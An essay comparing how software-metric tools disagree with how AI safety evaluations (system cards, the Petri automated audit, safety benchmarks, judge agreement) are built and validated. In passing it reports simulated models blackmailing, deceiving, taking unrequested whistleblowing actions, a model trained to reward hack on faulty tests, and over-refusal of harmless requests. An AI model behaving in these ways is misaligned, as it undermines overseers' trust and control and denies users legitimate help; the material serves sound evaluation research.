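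In 2008, Lincke, Lundberg and Löwe compared tools that calculate the Chidamber-Kemerer metrics. They found that the tools gave different values for the same metric because their makers had interpreted it differently, according to *Investigating Differences and Commonalities of Software Metric Tools* (Aversano, Grasso and colleagues, 2017).

Aversano and colleagues then ran nine tools on three Java systems. For the smallest, SimMetrics, they counted 2,238 lines of code by hand. Four tools matched this count, and Understand was one line short. Stan4j reported 2,467 because it included blank lines inside methods, and JArchitect reported 1,191. Aversano and colleagues say JArchitect's count is low because it treats a whole method as one statement, but that can't be the full explanation, since the system has only about 280 methods. Zarić and Rakić, who also used JArchitect, label its count as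 logical lines of code, which seems a more likely explanation.

A difference like this matters more for cut-offs than for rankings. JArchitect's count was 53% of the usual figure for SimMetrics and 51% for the largest system, CruiseControl. A tool that always reports about half as many lines will put programs in much the same order, but a team that switches to it should also halve any limit on length. (For the third system, JArchitect's line count is identical to its count for SimMetrics, which is probably a copying error.)

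Other differences are harder to correct. Tools counted between 755 and 4,389 comment lines in SimMetrics, because some count only comments between opening and closing symbols. For CruiseControl, five tools put the average cyclomatic complexity between 1.80 and 2.26, well below McCabe's suggested limit of 10, while a sixth, CCCC, gave 22.09, more than twice the limit.

Tools can report different values for the same metric partly because its name does not specify exactly what to count. For example, a switch statement chooses between several cases. A function containing only a switch with ten cases and a default has a cyclomatic complexity of 2 if the whole switch counts as one decision, 11 if each case counts, and 12 if the default counts as well. SonarSource documents the last rule for C and C++, and has separate lists of what to count in other languages. Fan-out has a similar ambiguity, as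 Nilson and colleagues point out. A function that calls `log` three times and `save` once has a fan-out of 2 if repeated calls count once, and 4 if they all count. One could also count the calls to `log` separately only when they pass different arguments.

The largest of these comparisons, *On the Lack of Consensus Among Technical Debt Detection Tools* (2021), ran six tools on 14,795 files from ten Java projects of the Apache Software Foundation. Technical debt means shortcuts in code that make later work harder. For one file, three of the tools reported 5,991, 6,301 and 13,533 lines of code. The file had only 7,631 lines in total, including blanks and comments, and the researchers could not explain the highest count, which came from Structure101.

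Cases this extreme must have been rare, because the tools' line counts correlated at 0.95 or higher. Agreement on complexity was weaker, with a correlation of 0.91 between the scores from Designite and Succinct Code Counter, which are both based on branches. The two tools' lists of the 20 most complex files had only 13.5 files in common on average. When each score was divided by the file's length, the correlation fell to 0.50 and the overlap to 2.9 files, so most of the agreement came from both tools giving high scores to long files. Scores can also differ because Succinct Code Counter gives 0 to a file without branches, while McCabe's definition gives every function at least 1. A file of ten functions without branches could therefore score 0 or 10.

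Structure101's results matched those of the other two tools even less, partly because its file-level measure, Fat, counts dependencies between the parts of a file and has little to do with cyclomatic complexity. The tools' results also differed on dependency cycles, in which packages of code depend on one another in a loop. In the project DeltaSpike, Designite found 8 packages involved in cycles, DV8 found 34 and Structure101 found 44. DV8 looks for pairs of packages that depend on each other, while the other two look for larger connected groups. This explains why DV8 reports more separate cycles, but not why Designite and Structure101 report different packages despite their similar definitions.

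Sometimes a tool doesn't follow even an agreed formula. Zarić and Rakić checked several tools by hand on small programs in Java and C. One metric they looked at was Halstead volume, a measure of size based on operators (symbols such as `+`) and operands (the names and values they act on). With N operators and operands in total, and n distinct ones, the volume is

V = N × log₂ n

One open-source tool reported an average Halstead volume of 1,704, but its own counts of operators and operands gave 2,408. Three tools reported averages of 148, 42 and 27 distinct operands for the same Java programs. Most of these open-source tools were small projects, and some needed repairs before Zarić and Rakić could use them, so the errors may be worse than in commercial products. But the tools they tested, including commercial ones, did not all agree on any metric, though they came closest on cyclomatic complexity.

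A study that finds a relationship between cyclomatic complexity and faults has tested the numbers from one tool, which depend on that tool's rule for switch statements. The relationship may well hold with another tool, particularly if the two rank files similarly, but a cut-off from the study may not. A team that wants to reuse the cut-off needs to know which tool and counting rules produced it.

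### Why tools report so many metrics

The number of metrics has grown partly because tools repeat a few basic counts. SonarSource lists 20 metrics under security, reliability and maintainability, but ten of them are the other ten restricted to new code. A second rating mode has its own version of the same 20, with names such as "bugs" in place of "reliability issues". Micro Focus lists averages as separate metrics, including the average number of binary decisions and the average number of catch clauses, which handle errors. SciTools' sixteen complexity metrics also repeat a few basic counts.

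Vendors also build new metrics from old ones. SonarQube assigns each of its maintainability rules a number of minutes for fixing a violation, and adds up the minutes across all violations to get the technical debt. It then divides the debt by the estimated time needed to write the program, by default 30 minutes per line. A program of 10,000 lines would take 5,000 hours, so 200 hours of debt gives a ratio of 4%. A ratio of up to 5% gets an A for maintainability. Neither the ratio nor the rating is among the 30 metrics that Nilson and colleagues found in the literature. All ten projects in *On the Lack of Consensus Among Technical Debt Detection Tools* received an A from SonarQube. They may all deserve it, but the grade can't be used to choose which one to work on first. DV8's measure of how well a project separates its modules ranged from 52% to 94% across the ten.

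*A Tool-Based Perspective on Software Code Maintainability Metrics* (Ardito, Coppola and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 43 studies and found 174 metrics, more than three-quarters of which appeared in only one study. Each metric gained a point for every paper that used or praised it and lost one for every paper that criticised it. Most scores equalled the number of papers mentioning the metric, because researchers usually applied metrics without commenting on their quality. A tool maker would therefore find few reasons in this literature to leave a metric out.

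At least one tool took metrics from research. Packt's *Lack of Cohesion in Methods and the LCOM4 metric*, from a guide to Sonar (later renamed SonarQube), describes LCOM4 as one of the tool's metrics. Another Packt page lists depth of inheritance as "to be implemented", with an open request in the developers' tracking system. In *SonarQube can calculate CK metrics?*, a thread on SonarSource's forum, one user, MioInoue, asked for the six Chidamber-Kemerer metrics. SonarSource replied that SonarQube calculated none of them and that the company had no short-term plan to add them.

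SonarQube's zero in the table is therefore partly due to the company removing metrics. In another forum thread, *How to measure Class Coupling metric with SonarQube*, users asked why the coupling metrics had gone. An employee answered that very few people had known what to do with them, and that for most users they were "just noise". The company has continued to remove metrics, and a user called guwirth noticed that several complexity metrics were gone from version 25.1, released in 2025.

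Removal can take years, however, and customers may not notice it. In *Need Sonarqube Metrics Definitions for out of box Sonarqube Metrics_List*, Sulam asked for the definitions of seven metrics that a client's system still requested from SonarQube. SonarSource replied that it had deprecated or removed all seven. It had deprecated some in version 4.2 but kept them until version 7.7. It had hidden others in version 6.7 and planned to drop them completely only in 10.1, although they had received no data for several years.

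SonarQube no longer reports coupling, which had some of the better evidence behind it, but it still reports the number of files. A SonarSource employee said the company dropped the coupling metrics because customers could not use them, and did not mention whether the metrics predicted faults. This evidence comes mostly from one company, and other vendors may have different reasons for what they report.

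## What AI safety evaluation suites report and how well their metrics are supported

AI developers publish most of their safety metrics in system cards, the long documents that accompany new models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, covers weapons and hacking capabilities, harmful requests, political even-handedness and much else. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), the announcement from the same day, gives most prominence to an automated behavioural audit, in which other AI models test the new one in thousands of simulated scenarios. A reader of the two documents would find results like these:

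| Test | Result for Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|
| Single harmful requests | Slightly fewer harmless replies than Opus 5, mainly on illegal substances |
| Longer harmful conversations | Better on biological weapons, worse on surveillance and influence operations |
| Election integrity | Slightly lower than Opus 5, within the margin of error |
| Malicious requests to the model as an agent | Lowest refusal rate of the models evaluated |
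| Prompt injection (malicious instructions hidden in material the model reads) | Similar to Opus 5 or better on every test |
| Automated behavioural audit | Best scores of any model to date |

Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests least often but helped most often with legitimate security work, which could both come from a general tendency to comply. Anthropic ran those tests without the extra safeguards it uses in production. In the audit, however, the model improved on recent Claude models on nearly every measure across roughly 2,000 scenarios, according to *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks* (Franzen, 2026). How reassuring that is depends on what the measures are and how good the evidence is for each one.

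Anthropic sometimes comments on how well its own metrics are supported. In the card for Claude Mythos 5.1, it called the result of a test on influence campaigns inconclusive because the test appeared saturated (scores were too close to the top of the scale to be informative) and its targets were simulated people.

Comparing system cards from different companies is harder because developers use different attacks, allow different numbers of attempts and choose different judges. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, found no broad safety protocol that anyone had applied consistently across ten leading models. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* compares that card with OpenAI's and Google's on transparency and verifiability, not on model safety. Running one tool, such as Petri, on every company's models gives a more direct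 comparison. Anthropic handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, partly so that people outside the company would see the results as neutral.

### How Petri produces a score

Seeds are the short written instructions given to Petri's auditor. Suppose a seed asks whether a model will report wrongdoing it finds in company files. The auditor makes a plan and writes the target's system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation starts. The auditor might tell the target that it works for a chemical company and can send emails. The auditor also simulates the tools. When the target opens a file, the auditor makes up the contents on the spot, and when the target sends an email, nothing is actually sent. If the conversation is unproductive, the auditor can rewind it and try another approach, or write the first words of the target's reply. Once the auditor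 ends the conversation, the judge scores the transcript.

Researchers used to build such environments by hand, including the fake emails and documents, and then read the transcripts themselves. Petri runs many seeds in parallel, so testing a new idea takes minutes of human effort.

At Petri's launch in October 2025, Anthropic published results from a trial with 14 models and 111 seeds. It called the reduction of behaviour to numbers "inherently reductive" and said it expected that "users will refine our pilot metrics, or build new ones". It also argued that coarse metrics help researchers decide what to work on, and that a transcript of bad behaviour is informative whatever the averages are. The second argument is a good one, because a transcript of a model blackmailing someone in a simulated office shows that the model can do so under those conditions. But saying that one model is less prone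 to blackmail than another requires a metric that measures the tendency properly.

In experiments on whistleblowing, Anthropic gave models routine tasks in fictional organisations, hid evidence of wrongdoing among the organisations' files, and changed one feature of the scenario at a time. Models tried less often to report the wrongdoing when the system prompt gave them less freedom to act, when the organisation's leaders were not involved, and when the wrongdoing was less serious. A metric of whistleblowing should respond to these changes, so the results are some evidence that it is valid. But models sometimes also tried to report conduct that was explicitly harmless, such as dumping clean water into the ocean. Anthropic suspects that they were partly following familiar story patterns. If so, a high score may partly measure how readily a model continues a whistleblower story, which could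 be a poor guide to what it would do with real company files.

A Petri score also depends on the mix of scenarios. Suppose an audit has 100 scenarios, and the judge gives five transcripts the maximum deception score of 1 and the rest 0. The average is 0.05. Adding 100 scenarios that give the model no reason to deceive anyone would halve the average to 0.025, although the model would behave as before. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026), which describes an updated version with 181 seeds, calls this mix "largely arbitrary". The mix, like the judge's uneven calibration, is a reason not to conclude from the October results that misaligned behaviour (about 0.15 to 0.44) is a bigger problem than sycophancy (below 0.04).

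Models' scores are only safely comparable if the scenarios stay the same. For Petri 2.0, Anthropic made the scenarios more realistic so that models would be less likely to detect that they were being tested. Several models then scored lower on unprompted initiative, the tendency to take surprising, high-impact actions that nobody requested. Anthropic read the transcripts and found that this was likely because the opportunities to misbehave now came later and among more mundane material, so some models missed them. Someone who compared the October and January scores might have concluded that the models had become more restrained.

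### The cost of many metrics

Anthropic's own audit works much like Petri. *Automated Behavioral Audit* summarizes the method used for Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier 2026 model. An investigator model ran 2,300 sessions based on about 1,150 handwritten scenarios, and a judge scored the model on roughly 30 dimensions. If the judge scored every session on every dimension, it produced about 69,000 scores for one model. In a separate section of the Mythos Preview system card, Anthropic also uses Petri to compare the model with other companies' models.

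The newer card for Claude Mythos 5.2, from November 2026, has at least nine subsections on the audit, according to the contents list in Mowshowitz (2026), *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. The ninth is about publishing harmful content to the public registries from which programmers download code. The card also has metrics based on the model's internal activity. According to cheema (2026), *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, an investigator examines that activity with interpretability tools, a judge scores the findings from 1 to 10, and Anthropic reports the share of transcripts that score 6 or more. Like a complexity limit of 10, this cut-off separates cases that barely differ, so small changes in scoring could change the share a lot if many transcripts score near 6.

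With this many metrics, some will appear to change by chance. Suppose a developer compares a new model with its predecessor on 38 metrics, that nothing has really changed, and that each comparison has a 5% risk of a false positive. If the metrics are independent, the probability of at least one false change is

1 − 0.95³⁸ ≈ 0.86

With 30 metrics the probability is 79%, and with eight it is 34%.

Petri's metrics are not independent, because a judge scores all of them from the same transcript. This makes at least one false change less likely, but it also makes false changes appear together. The average number of false changes stays at 38 × 0.05 = 1.9 even if the metrics are closely related. If the probability of at least one false change dropped to 40%, there would be almost five on average whenever any occurred. Five metrics that worsen together look like a trend, and a reader might find them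 more convincing than a single bad result.

The simplest remedy is to divide the 5% threshold by the number of tests, which gives about 0.13% for each of 38 metrics. This keeps the chance of any false alarm at or below 5%, but it also misses more real changes. It may therefore be unsuitable for safety testing, where missing a real deterioration can be worse than investigating a false one.

A large number of scores can also make the results look more precise than they are. For each model in Petri 2.0, two auditor models each ran all 181 seeds, and three judges scored each of the 362 transcripts, for a total of 1,086 scores. But the three judges read the same conversations, and both auditors worked from the same seeds. In the extreme case, if all six scores for a seed always agreed, there would be only 181 separate observations, and a confidence interval that treated the 1,086 scores as independent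 would be too narrow by a factor of about 2.4.

### Keeping eight dimensions of 38

Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, used a much smaller set of metrics. They trained Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model, on coding problems with faulty tests, so that it learned to cheat by exploiting the tests. This kind of cheating, called reward hacking, can make a model misbehave in unrelated situations too. They measured that wider misbehaviour with 101 of Petri's 173 seeds and 8 of its 38 dimensions.

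They gave two reasons for dropping the other 30. Some of Petri's dimensions, such as how funny a model is or whether it takes up spiritual practice unprompted, have little to do with misalignment. They also wanted dimensions that show differences between models. Neither reason implies that the discarded dimensions are invalid. A humour score might be good for studying a model's character, and a dimension on which all current models score near zero could become useful if a worse model appeared. Showing differences between models is also a weaker requirement than Schneidewind's test of discriminative power, which checks a metric against an outside criterion, because two models can differ on a dimension for reasons unrelated to safety.

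The eight dimensions overlap, judging by their descriptions. Four are general: whether the model does something concerning, something clearly bad with no mitigating factors, something disappointing, or something that warrants attention for any reason. The other four are more specific:

- reasoning that does not match the model's output
- deceiving the user on its own initiative
- following egregiously inappropriate system prompts
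- helping people with clearly harmful misuse

Jose and Stastny averaged all eight dimensions with two other tests, weighting all ten equally because they considered the dimensions quite different from one another. That is doubtful for the four general dimensions, which make up 40% of the total, because a single bad act would probably raise the scores on all four.

Averaging the eight dimensions into one score avoids the problem of multiple tests. The researchers first trained some models on synthetic documents that described reward hacking as acceptable, hoping to stop the misbehaviour from spreading, but the training had the opposite effect. After learning to reward hack, the four models with this training scored between 0.37 and 0.55 for misalignment, while the five without it scored between 0.25 and 0.36. The p-value was 0.008, the lowest possible with so few training runs. If the researchers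 had tested each dimension separately and divided the 5% threshold by eight, the threshold would have been about 0.006, and no difference on any dimension, however large, could have been significant.

The experiment also provides some evidence that the metrics work. Models that had learned to cheat did worse on most of the tests than models that had not, as we would expect if cheating spreads to other behaviour and the tests measure misalignment. However, the evidence comes from one base model, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 served as both auditor and judge. Another judge might have scored the two groups closer together.

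### What reviews of benchmarks have found

Most safety benchmarks are simpler than Petri and use a fixed list of prompts. Yu and colleagues reviewed 210 benchmarks and found that 170 (81%) test only for known risks with predetermined prompts. Another 33 look for new versions of risks researchers already understand, for example by generating variations on an attack. Five cover problems that are well documented in machine learning research but rarely treated as safety issues, such as real inputs that differ from the training data. Only two look for risks nobody has anticipated.

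A test of a known risk can still be good evidence about that risk, but its score should not be read as a measure of safety in general. Only 72 of the benchmarks (34%) state which risks they leave out. Petri's auditor can improvise and might find something unexpected, but a person still has to write the seeds and choose the dimensions.

Of the benchmarks, 166 (79%) rely mainly or entirely on pass rates, which also ignore severity. If the number of prompts is the same, a model that helps with five insults gets the same score as one that helps with five nerve agents. Only 36 benchmarks distinguish between levels of severity, and only 14 of those justify the levels, for instance by citing earlier research or an industry standard. The other 22 rely on their makers' judgement or on labels from a language model, or give no reason for the levels.

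Benchmarks also cover some capabilities much more than others. *Measurement Without Validity* cites an analysis that matched 194,955 benchmark questions to a list of model capabilities based on the EU's AI Act. In that analysis, about 62% of the relevant coverage concerned hallucination (making things up) and 31% concerned reliable performance. None concerned evading human oversight, self-replication or autonomous AI development. Audits fill part of this gap, since Petri has seeds about avoiding shutdown and seeking power, but there is also the least real-world experience of these behaviours to check scores against.

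Bean and colleagues (2025) reviewed the construct validity of 445 language-model benchmarks, which were not limited to safety. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) reports that more than half had a contested definition of what they measured or no definition. Slightly less than half offered neither a rationale nor empirical evidence that they measured it. Because a written rationale alone counted as validation, many of the rest may also lack empirical evidence. A contested definition is a smaller problem than a missing one, because readers can at least check whether the benchmark fits the definition.

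Ulurmak and Kurban report that only 16% of the work that Bean and colleagues reviewed used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. The 86% chance of a false change calculated above assumed that each difference was tested. Without a test, a reader cannot tell whether a gap of two points is larger than the gap between two runs of the same model. Small gaps are common. Ulurmak and Kurban describe an analysis of 60 widely used benchmarks in which 29 were highly saturated, meaning that the best models scored too close together to rank with confidence. The saturation rate was 43% for benchmarks less than two years old and 55% for those more than five years old.

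All these reviews count how people build and report benchmarks. Nilson and colleagues instead checked 30 metrics for published studies linking them to an outcome, and accepted 12. No one seems to have done the same for an AI safety suite. Jose and Stastny selected 8 of 38 dimensions for relevance and for differences between models, but didn't require a link to any outcome, so the two counts aren't comparable. A count for a safety suite would also have to specify the suite's version. Petri went from 111 seeds to 181 in about three months, and evidence for a dimension under the old seeds might not apply to the new ones.

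### Agreement between raters and between judges

Reliability is easier to check than validity, since one only needs a second rater. But simple agreement can be misleading when nearly all the answers are the same. Take the refusal benchmark with 200 replies, and suppose that two judges each count 188 refusals. They agree on 178 refusals and 2 failures, so they agree on 180 of the 200 replies, or 90%. Two judges who labelled replies at random, each calling 94% of them refusals, would agree on 88.7%. Cohen's kappa, a common statistic for two raters, corrects for this:

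κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.900 − 0.887) / (1 − 0.887) ≈ 0.11

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The two judges report the same refusal rate, but each counted 12 replies as failures, and only two replies were on both lists. Someone trying to fix the failures would work from a mostly different list depending on which judge they used.

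*Measurement Without Validity* surveyed 55 papers on evaluating AI agents and found that 26 reported no statistic of this kind. Its author and three language models classified the papers independently and agreed well on this question, with a score of 0.83 on Krippendorff's alpha, a related statistic that can handle more than two raters. They agreed less on whether each paper had used an appropriate statistic. The author estimated that about 80% had a missing, incomplete or unsuitable one, but the four raters' figures ranged from 61% to 84%. The author chose the papers to illustrate particular kinds of failure, along with some good practice, rather than sampling at random, so the percentages may not hold for the field as a whole.

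The paper proposes a minimum alpha of 0.70 for safety scores and 0.80 for scores that decide whether a company may release a model. Nobody has shown that decisions get worse below these thresholds, but system cards could at least report alpha against them. Petri 2.0's judges, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1, come from three companies and scored the same transcripts, so one could calculate their agreement on every dimension, which an average of the three scores hides.

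Judges that agree may all be making the same errors if they were trained on similar text. A judge may also favour its own output, a problem Ulurmak and Kurban list among their findings. Two of the three judges, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, were also among the models under test. Using several judges reduces the effect of this bias, but only a comparison with human raters can reveal an error they all make.

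The judge is also only the last source of error. *Measurement Without Validity* treats an agent test as three layers (the tasks, the simulated users or surroundings, and the scoring) and proposes that the validity of the whole is at most the product of the three:

V ≤ V₁ × V₂ × V₃

If the layers kept 70%, 80% and 75% of the valid signal, the result would keep at most 42%. The percentages are invented, and the paper presents the calculation as a rule of thumb. But there is real evidence of problems in the first two layers. An agent that did nothing passed 38% of the time on one set of airline booking tasks. On a set of retail tasks, agents' success rates varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model played the customer. Both examples concern ability rather than safety, but Petri also relies on models to invent the scenario and play the user, so its scores might also change with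 a different auditor.

### What benchmark developers say and use

Human raters also often disagree about safety. *Between Rigor and Reality* interviewed five developers of safety benchmarks between November 2025 and January 2026, four of whom worked in industry. One, who had built a mental health benchmark, said that even psychiatric clinicians struggled to agree on what counts as harm. He held several training sessions and rounds of rating to bring them closer to agreement. Another considered disagreement a genuine feature of safety because, for example, people in different cultures recognise different stereotypes.

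Raters may disagree on some items because the instructions are vague and on others because they have different values. Training can resolve the first kind of disagreement, but it may only teach raters with different values to apply one side's answer consistently. Benchmark developers acknowledge some uncertainty about the labels in 94% of the 210 benchmarks that Yu and colleagues reviewed, and many deal with it by removing items on which raters disagree. This raises the reported agreement, but it also removes the borderline requests on which a model's judgement matters most.

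The benchmark developers hoped people would use their benchmarks to track progress, compare models and hold companies accountable, but they often did not know whether anyone did. One had put a benchmark online and presented it at a conference but had not found out whether any model developer had adopted it. Another said that a good or bad score has no clear consequences, except that a company can say its product is okay. This developer saw many safety benchmarks as part of a publicity campaign.

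The participants from industry relied on internal tests rather than published benchmarks for their own companies' decisions. These tests included red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave), user logs and user feedback. The sample was five people recruited through the researchers' contacts and social media, so it cannot show how common this practice is. The preference makes sense, because logs and feedback come from a product's actual users, whose requests may not resemble a benchmark's fixed prompts. But companies rarely share their internal tests, so outsiders cannot check whether they are better validated than published benchmarks.

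## Whether metrics with the same name measure the same thing

Seven of the 12 code metrics that Nilson and colleagues accepted measure cohesion, but metrics of the same attribute can still give conflicting results. Suppose a class has four methods and two data fields, *a* and *b*. Methods 1 and 2 use only *a*, and methods 3 and 4 use only *b*, so a programmer could easily split the class in two. Several metrics named LCOM (lack of cohesion in methods) are meant to detect this, and a higher value means less cohesion.

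LCOM1 counts the pairs of methods that have no field in common. In a class with four methods, where two of the six possible pairs share a field, LCOM1 is 4. LCOM2, the 1994 Chidamber-Kemerer version, subtracts the number of pairs that share a field from that count, with a minimum of zero, which gives 4 − 2 = 2. LCOM3 treats methods that share a field as connected and counts the separate groups, which also gives 2.

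Now let method 2 use both fields. Four pairs share a field, two do not, and all four methods form one connected group.

| Metric | Original class | After the change | Best possible value |
|---|---|---|---|
| LCOM1: pairs sharing no field | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| LCOM2: pairs sharing none minus pairs sharing some | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| LCOM3: connected groups | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| LCOM5: (m − average number of methods using each field) / (m − 1), for m methods | 0.67 | 0.5 | 0 |

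All four values fall, as they should. But LCOM2 and LCOM3 now give the class their best possible value, while LCOM1 and LCOM5 still show a lack of cohesion, because method 1 has nothing in common with methods 3 and 4.

*A Unified Framework for Cohesion Measurement in Object-Oriented Systems* (Briand, Daly and Wüst, 1998) traces LCOM1 and LCOM3, two measures of lack of cohesion in methods, to an ambiguous definition that Chidamber and Kemerer gave in 1991. Brian Henderson-Sellers took it to mean counting pairs of methods, while Hitz and Montazeri took it to mean counting groups of methods. By 1998 there were 15 cohesion measures for object-oriented programs. The name LCOM2 also refers to more than one formula. According to SciTools' *Chidamber & Kemerer*, the metric also known as LCOM2 in the tool Understand is a percentage, with a different formula from the one published in 1994.

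Some of the variants correct faults in earlier ones. Programmers often write small access methods that read or set one field, and other methods call these instead of using the field directly. LCOM3 then treats the calling methods as isolated, so the class looks less cohesive than it is. Hitz and Montazeri proposed LCOM4, which also connects two methods if one calls the other. In an example from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which publishes a tool for these metrics, a class with four methods scores 5, 4, 3, 1 and 11/12 on LCOM1 to LCOM5. Its LCOM4 score of 1 is the best possible, but its LCOM5 score of 11/12 is close to that of a class in which no two methods share a field, which scores 1.

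The choice of variant can also change the result of a validation study. *Empirical Studies of Quality Models in Object-Oriented Systems* (Briand and Wüst, 2002) summarises two studies that tested all five LCOM variants against faults, one on the Maryland student systems and one on a commercial C++ system. LCOM3 was significantly related to faults in both studies, LCOM1 and LCOM2 only in the commercial system, and LCOM4 and LCOM5 in neither. Some of these results may have been close to the significance threshold, so they do not prove that LCOM3 predicts faults better than the others. But a researcher who tested only one variant could have concluded either that cohesion matters for faults or that it does not, depending on the variant.

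Another measure in the same two studies, ICH, counts calls between a class's own methods, so a high value is supposed to mean high cohesion. Classes with higher values had more faults, the opposite of what the theory of cohesion predicts. Larger classes usually contain more of these calls, so ICH may have been measuring size.

### Reducing many code metrics to a few dimensions

Factor analysis is a statistical method for estimating how many different things a set of metrics measures. If ten metrics rise and fall together across a thousand classes, one underlying dimension, called a factor, can account for most of their variation. Each metric has a loading on each factor, which is near 1 if the metric follows the factor closely and near 0 if it hardly follows it.

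*Assessing the Construct Validity of Object-Oriented, Class-Level Code Quality Metrics* (Arif, Kuutila and Ralph, 2026) describes an early study that reduced 16 complexity metrics to five dimensions, including size and control flow, and another that reduced 18 metrics for a telephone switching system to four. It also reports that *Exploring the relationships between design measures and software quality in object-oriented systems* (Briand, Wüst and colleagues, 2000) found many object-oriented measures redundant because they captured similar attributes. A related analysis by Briand, Devanbu and Melo of their own coupling measures only partly supported the theory behind those measures.

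In their own, much broader study, Arif and colleagues calculated 63 class-level metrics from three tools (Designite, JHawk and Understand) for 1,279 classes of Apache Maven, a program that builds other software. They expected five factors: size, cohesion, inheritance, incoming coupling (how much other classes use a class) and outgoing coupling (how much a class uses others). They found six, because inheritance split into one factor for a class's parents and another for its children.

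The researchers then tested the result on 22 other Java projects. Of the 63 metrics, 24 followed the factor they were supposed to measure. Ten had followed a different factor, and ten had followed none closely. Another ten fitted the Maven data but had low loadings in the second test. The study could not assess the remaining nine because they were so similar to other metrics that the analysis could not run with them included.

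JHawk and Understand both report coupling between objects, but JHawk's values correlated with incoming coupling and Understand's with outgoing coupling. A team that switched from JHawk to Understand could therefore find that its "most coupled" classes were now the ones that depend on many others, rather than the ones many others depend on. Designite's depth of inheritance correlated at only 0.27 and 0.33 with the other two tools' versions, a discrepancy that Arif and colleagues did not investigate. JHawk's LCOM2 correlated more strongly with size than with cohesion.

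A metric can fail this test and still be useful. Response for a class did not fit any of the six factors well, although it had one of the best records in Jabangwe and colleagues' review. It counts both a class's own methods and the methods they call, so it probably mixes size with coupling. This makes it hard to interpret, but it can still predict faults well if size and coupling are both related to faults.

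The evidence for the 24 successful metrics is also weaker than it appears. Arif and colleagues removed metrics that followed the wrong factor before running the second test, which made the remaining metrics more likely to group as expected. The three remaining cohesion metrics are all variants of LCOM, so they may agree because their formulas are similar, as Arif and colleagues acknowledge. Factor analysis can show that several metrics measure the same thing, but whether that thing is cohesion depends on how the metrics and cohesion are defined.

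They advise developers to estimate an attribute from several metrics rather than one, by combining them into a factor score that weights each metric by how closely it follows the factor. This reduces the influence of any one formula, but it would not help much with cohesion, because all the available formulas could share the same fault.

### Convergent and discriminant validity

Two metrics of the same attribute should agree (convergent validity), and metrics of different attributes should not agree too closely (discriminant validity). *Teaching Software Metrology* (2024) applies these definitions from psychology to code metrics. In 1959 Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed testing both properties at once. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) explain in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* that the full design measures every attribute with every method and then compares all the correlations.

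For AI models, one could measure both refusal and bias in two ways, with multiple-choice questions and with written answers scored by a judge model. The correlations below are invented.

| Pair of tests | What they share | Good result | Bad result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal by multiple choice, refusal by judge | Attribute | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Refusal by judge, bias by judge | Method | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Refusal by multiple choice, bias by judge | Neither | 0.2 | 0.1 |

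In the good result, the two refusal tests agree despite their different methods, and sharing a judge makes little difference. In the bad result, the two refusal tests barely agree, but the two judge-scored tests agree strongly. The judge-scored results then depend more on how models write answers, or on the judge's scoring tendencies, than on refusal or bias. The second row is the reason for using more than one method. With only judge-scored tests, a researcher could not tell whether scores agreed because the tests measured the same attribute or because they used the same method.

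### Agreement among AI benchmarks

Desai and colleagues adapted this approach to existing benchmarks, which were not designed to cover every combination of attribute and method. They ran 53 models from 31 families on 56 benchmarks, 17 for capabilities and 39 for safety. Developers often describe the aims of their benchmarks vaguely, so the researchers sorted the benchmarks into 11 groups, such as reasoning, refusal and bias. Psychologists usually compare a new test with one they already trust. Few if any AI benchmarks are trusted to that degree, so the researchers compared each benchmark with all the others in its group.

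The rank correlation between each pair of benchmarks measures how similarly the two ranked the models. It is 1 if the rankings are identical, 0 if they are unrelated, and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. The analysis excludes four saturated benchmarks, on which the best model scored barely higher than the median model.

They left out four more benchmarks after comparing their rankings with those from HELM, the Stanford project that also produces HELM Safety. The average correlation with HELM was 0.25 on these four and 0.74 on the ten others that the two projects shared. All four require free-text answers and count only exact matches as correct. The prompt for one of them, bAbI, called for a single-word reply, but 52 of its 1,000 questions had two-word answers such as "west north", so any model that followed the instruction got those questions wrong. Of the models tested, 47 got all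 52 wrong.

The comparison with HELM was a good way to find broken scoring, but it is weak evidence that the other rankings are right. Only three models appeared in both projects, and the correlation between two rankings of three models can take only four values unless there are ties. The researchers also removed the four benchmarks because their rankings disagreed with HELM's, which raised the average correlation. That left 48 benchmarks for the main analysis.

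Capability benchmarks in the same group generally ranked models similarly. Safety benchmarks agreed much less, and their average correlation within groups was 0.29 lower. Many correlations among refusal, safety detection (recognising unsafe text) and bias benchmarks were near zero or negative. A developer could therefore make a model look better or worse than a competitor's by choosing a different refusal benchmark. The gap in average correlation between capability and safety benchmarks was 0.21 for models released before October 2024 and 0.38 for later ones, so it does not come only from older models.

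Some of the disagreement could be noise. Even if two benchmarks measure the same attribute, random error lowers the correlation between them. The highest expected correlation is the square root of the product of their reliabilities, so two benchmarks that each have a reliability of 0.5 would correlate at about 0.5 at most. Removing saturated benchmarks deals with only the worst cases. Negative correlations are harder to explain by noise, unless they are close to zero.

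By contrast, capability benchmarks with different names may measure the same thing. A reasoning benchmark and a knowledge benchmark agreed about as well as two reasoning benchmarks did, so the scores give little reason to treat reasoning and knowledge as separate attributes. Summarisation was the only capability whose scores were distinct from the rest.

Over-refusal benchmarks, which test whether models refuse harmless requests, show discriminant validity. Researchers created them to catch the excessive caution that refusal benchmarks reward. Models that did better on refusal benchmarks tended to do worse on over-refusal benchmarks, with an average correlation of −0.42. The over-refusal benchmark OR-Bench also agreed far better with its own group than with any of the three capability groups it was compared with. A negative correlation could also arise if both kinds of benchmark measured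 the same reluctance to answer but scored it in opposite directions. Even then, reporting both would be useful, because a model that refused everything could not score well on both.

### Scoring format and the case of BBQ

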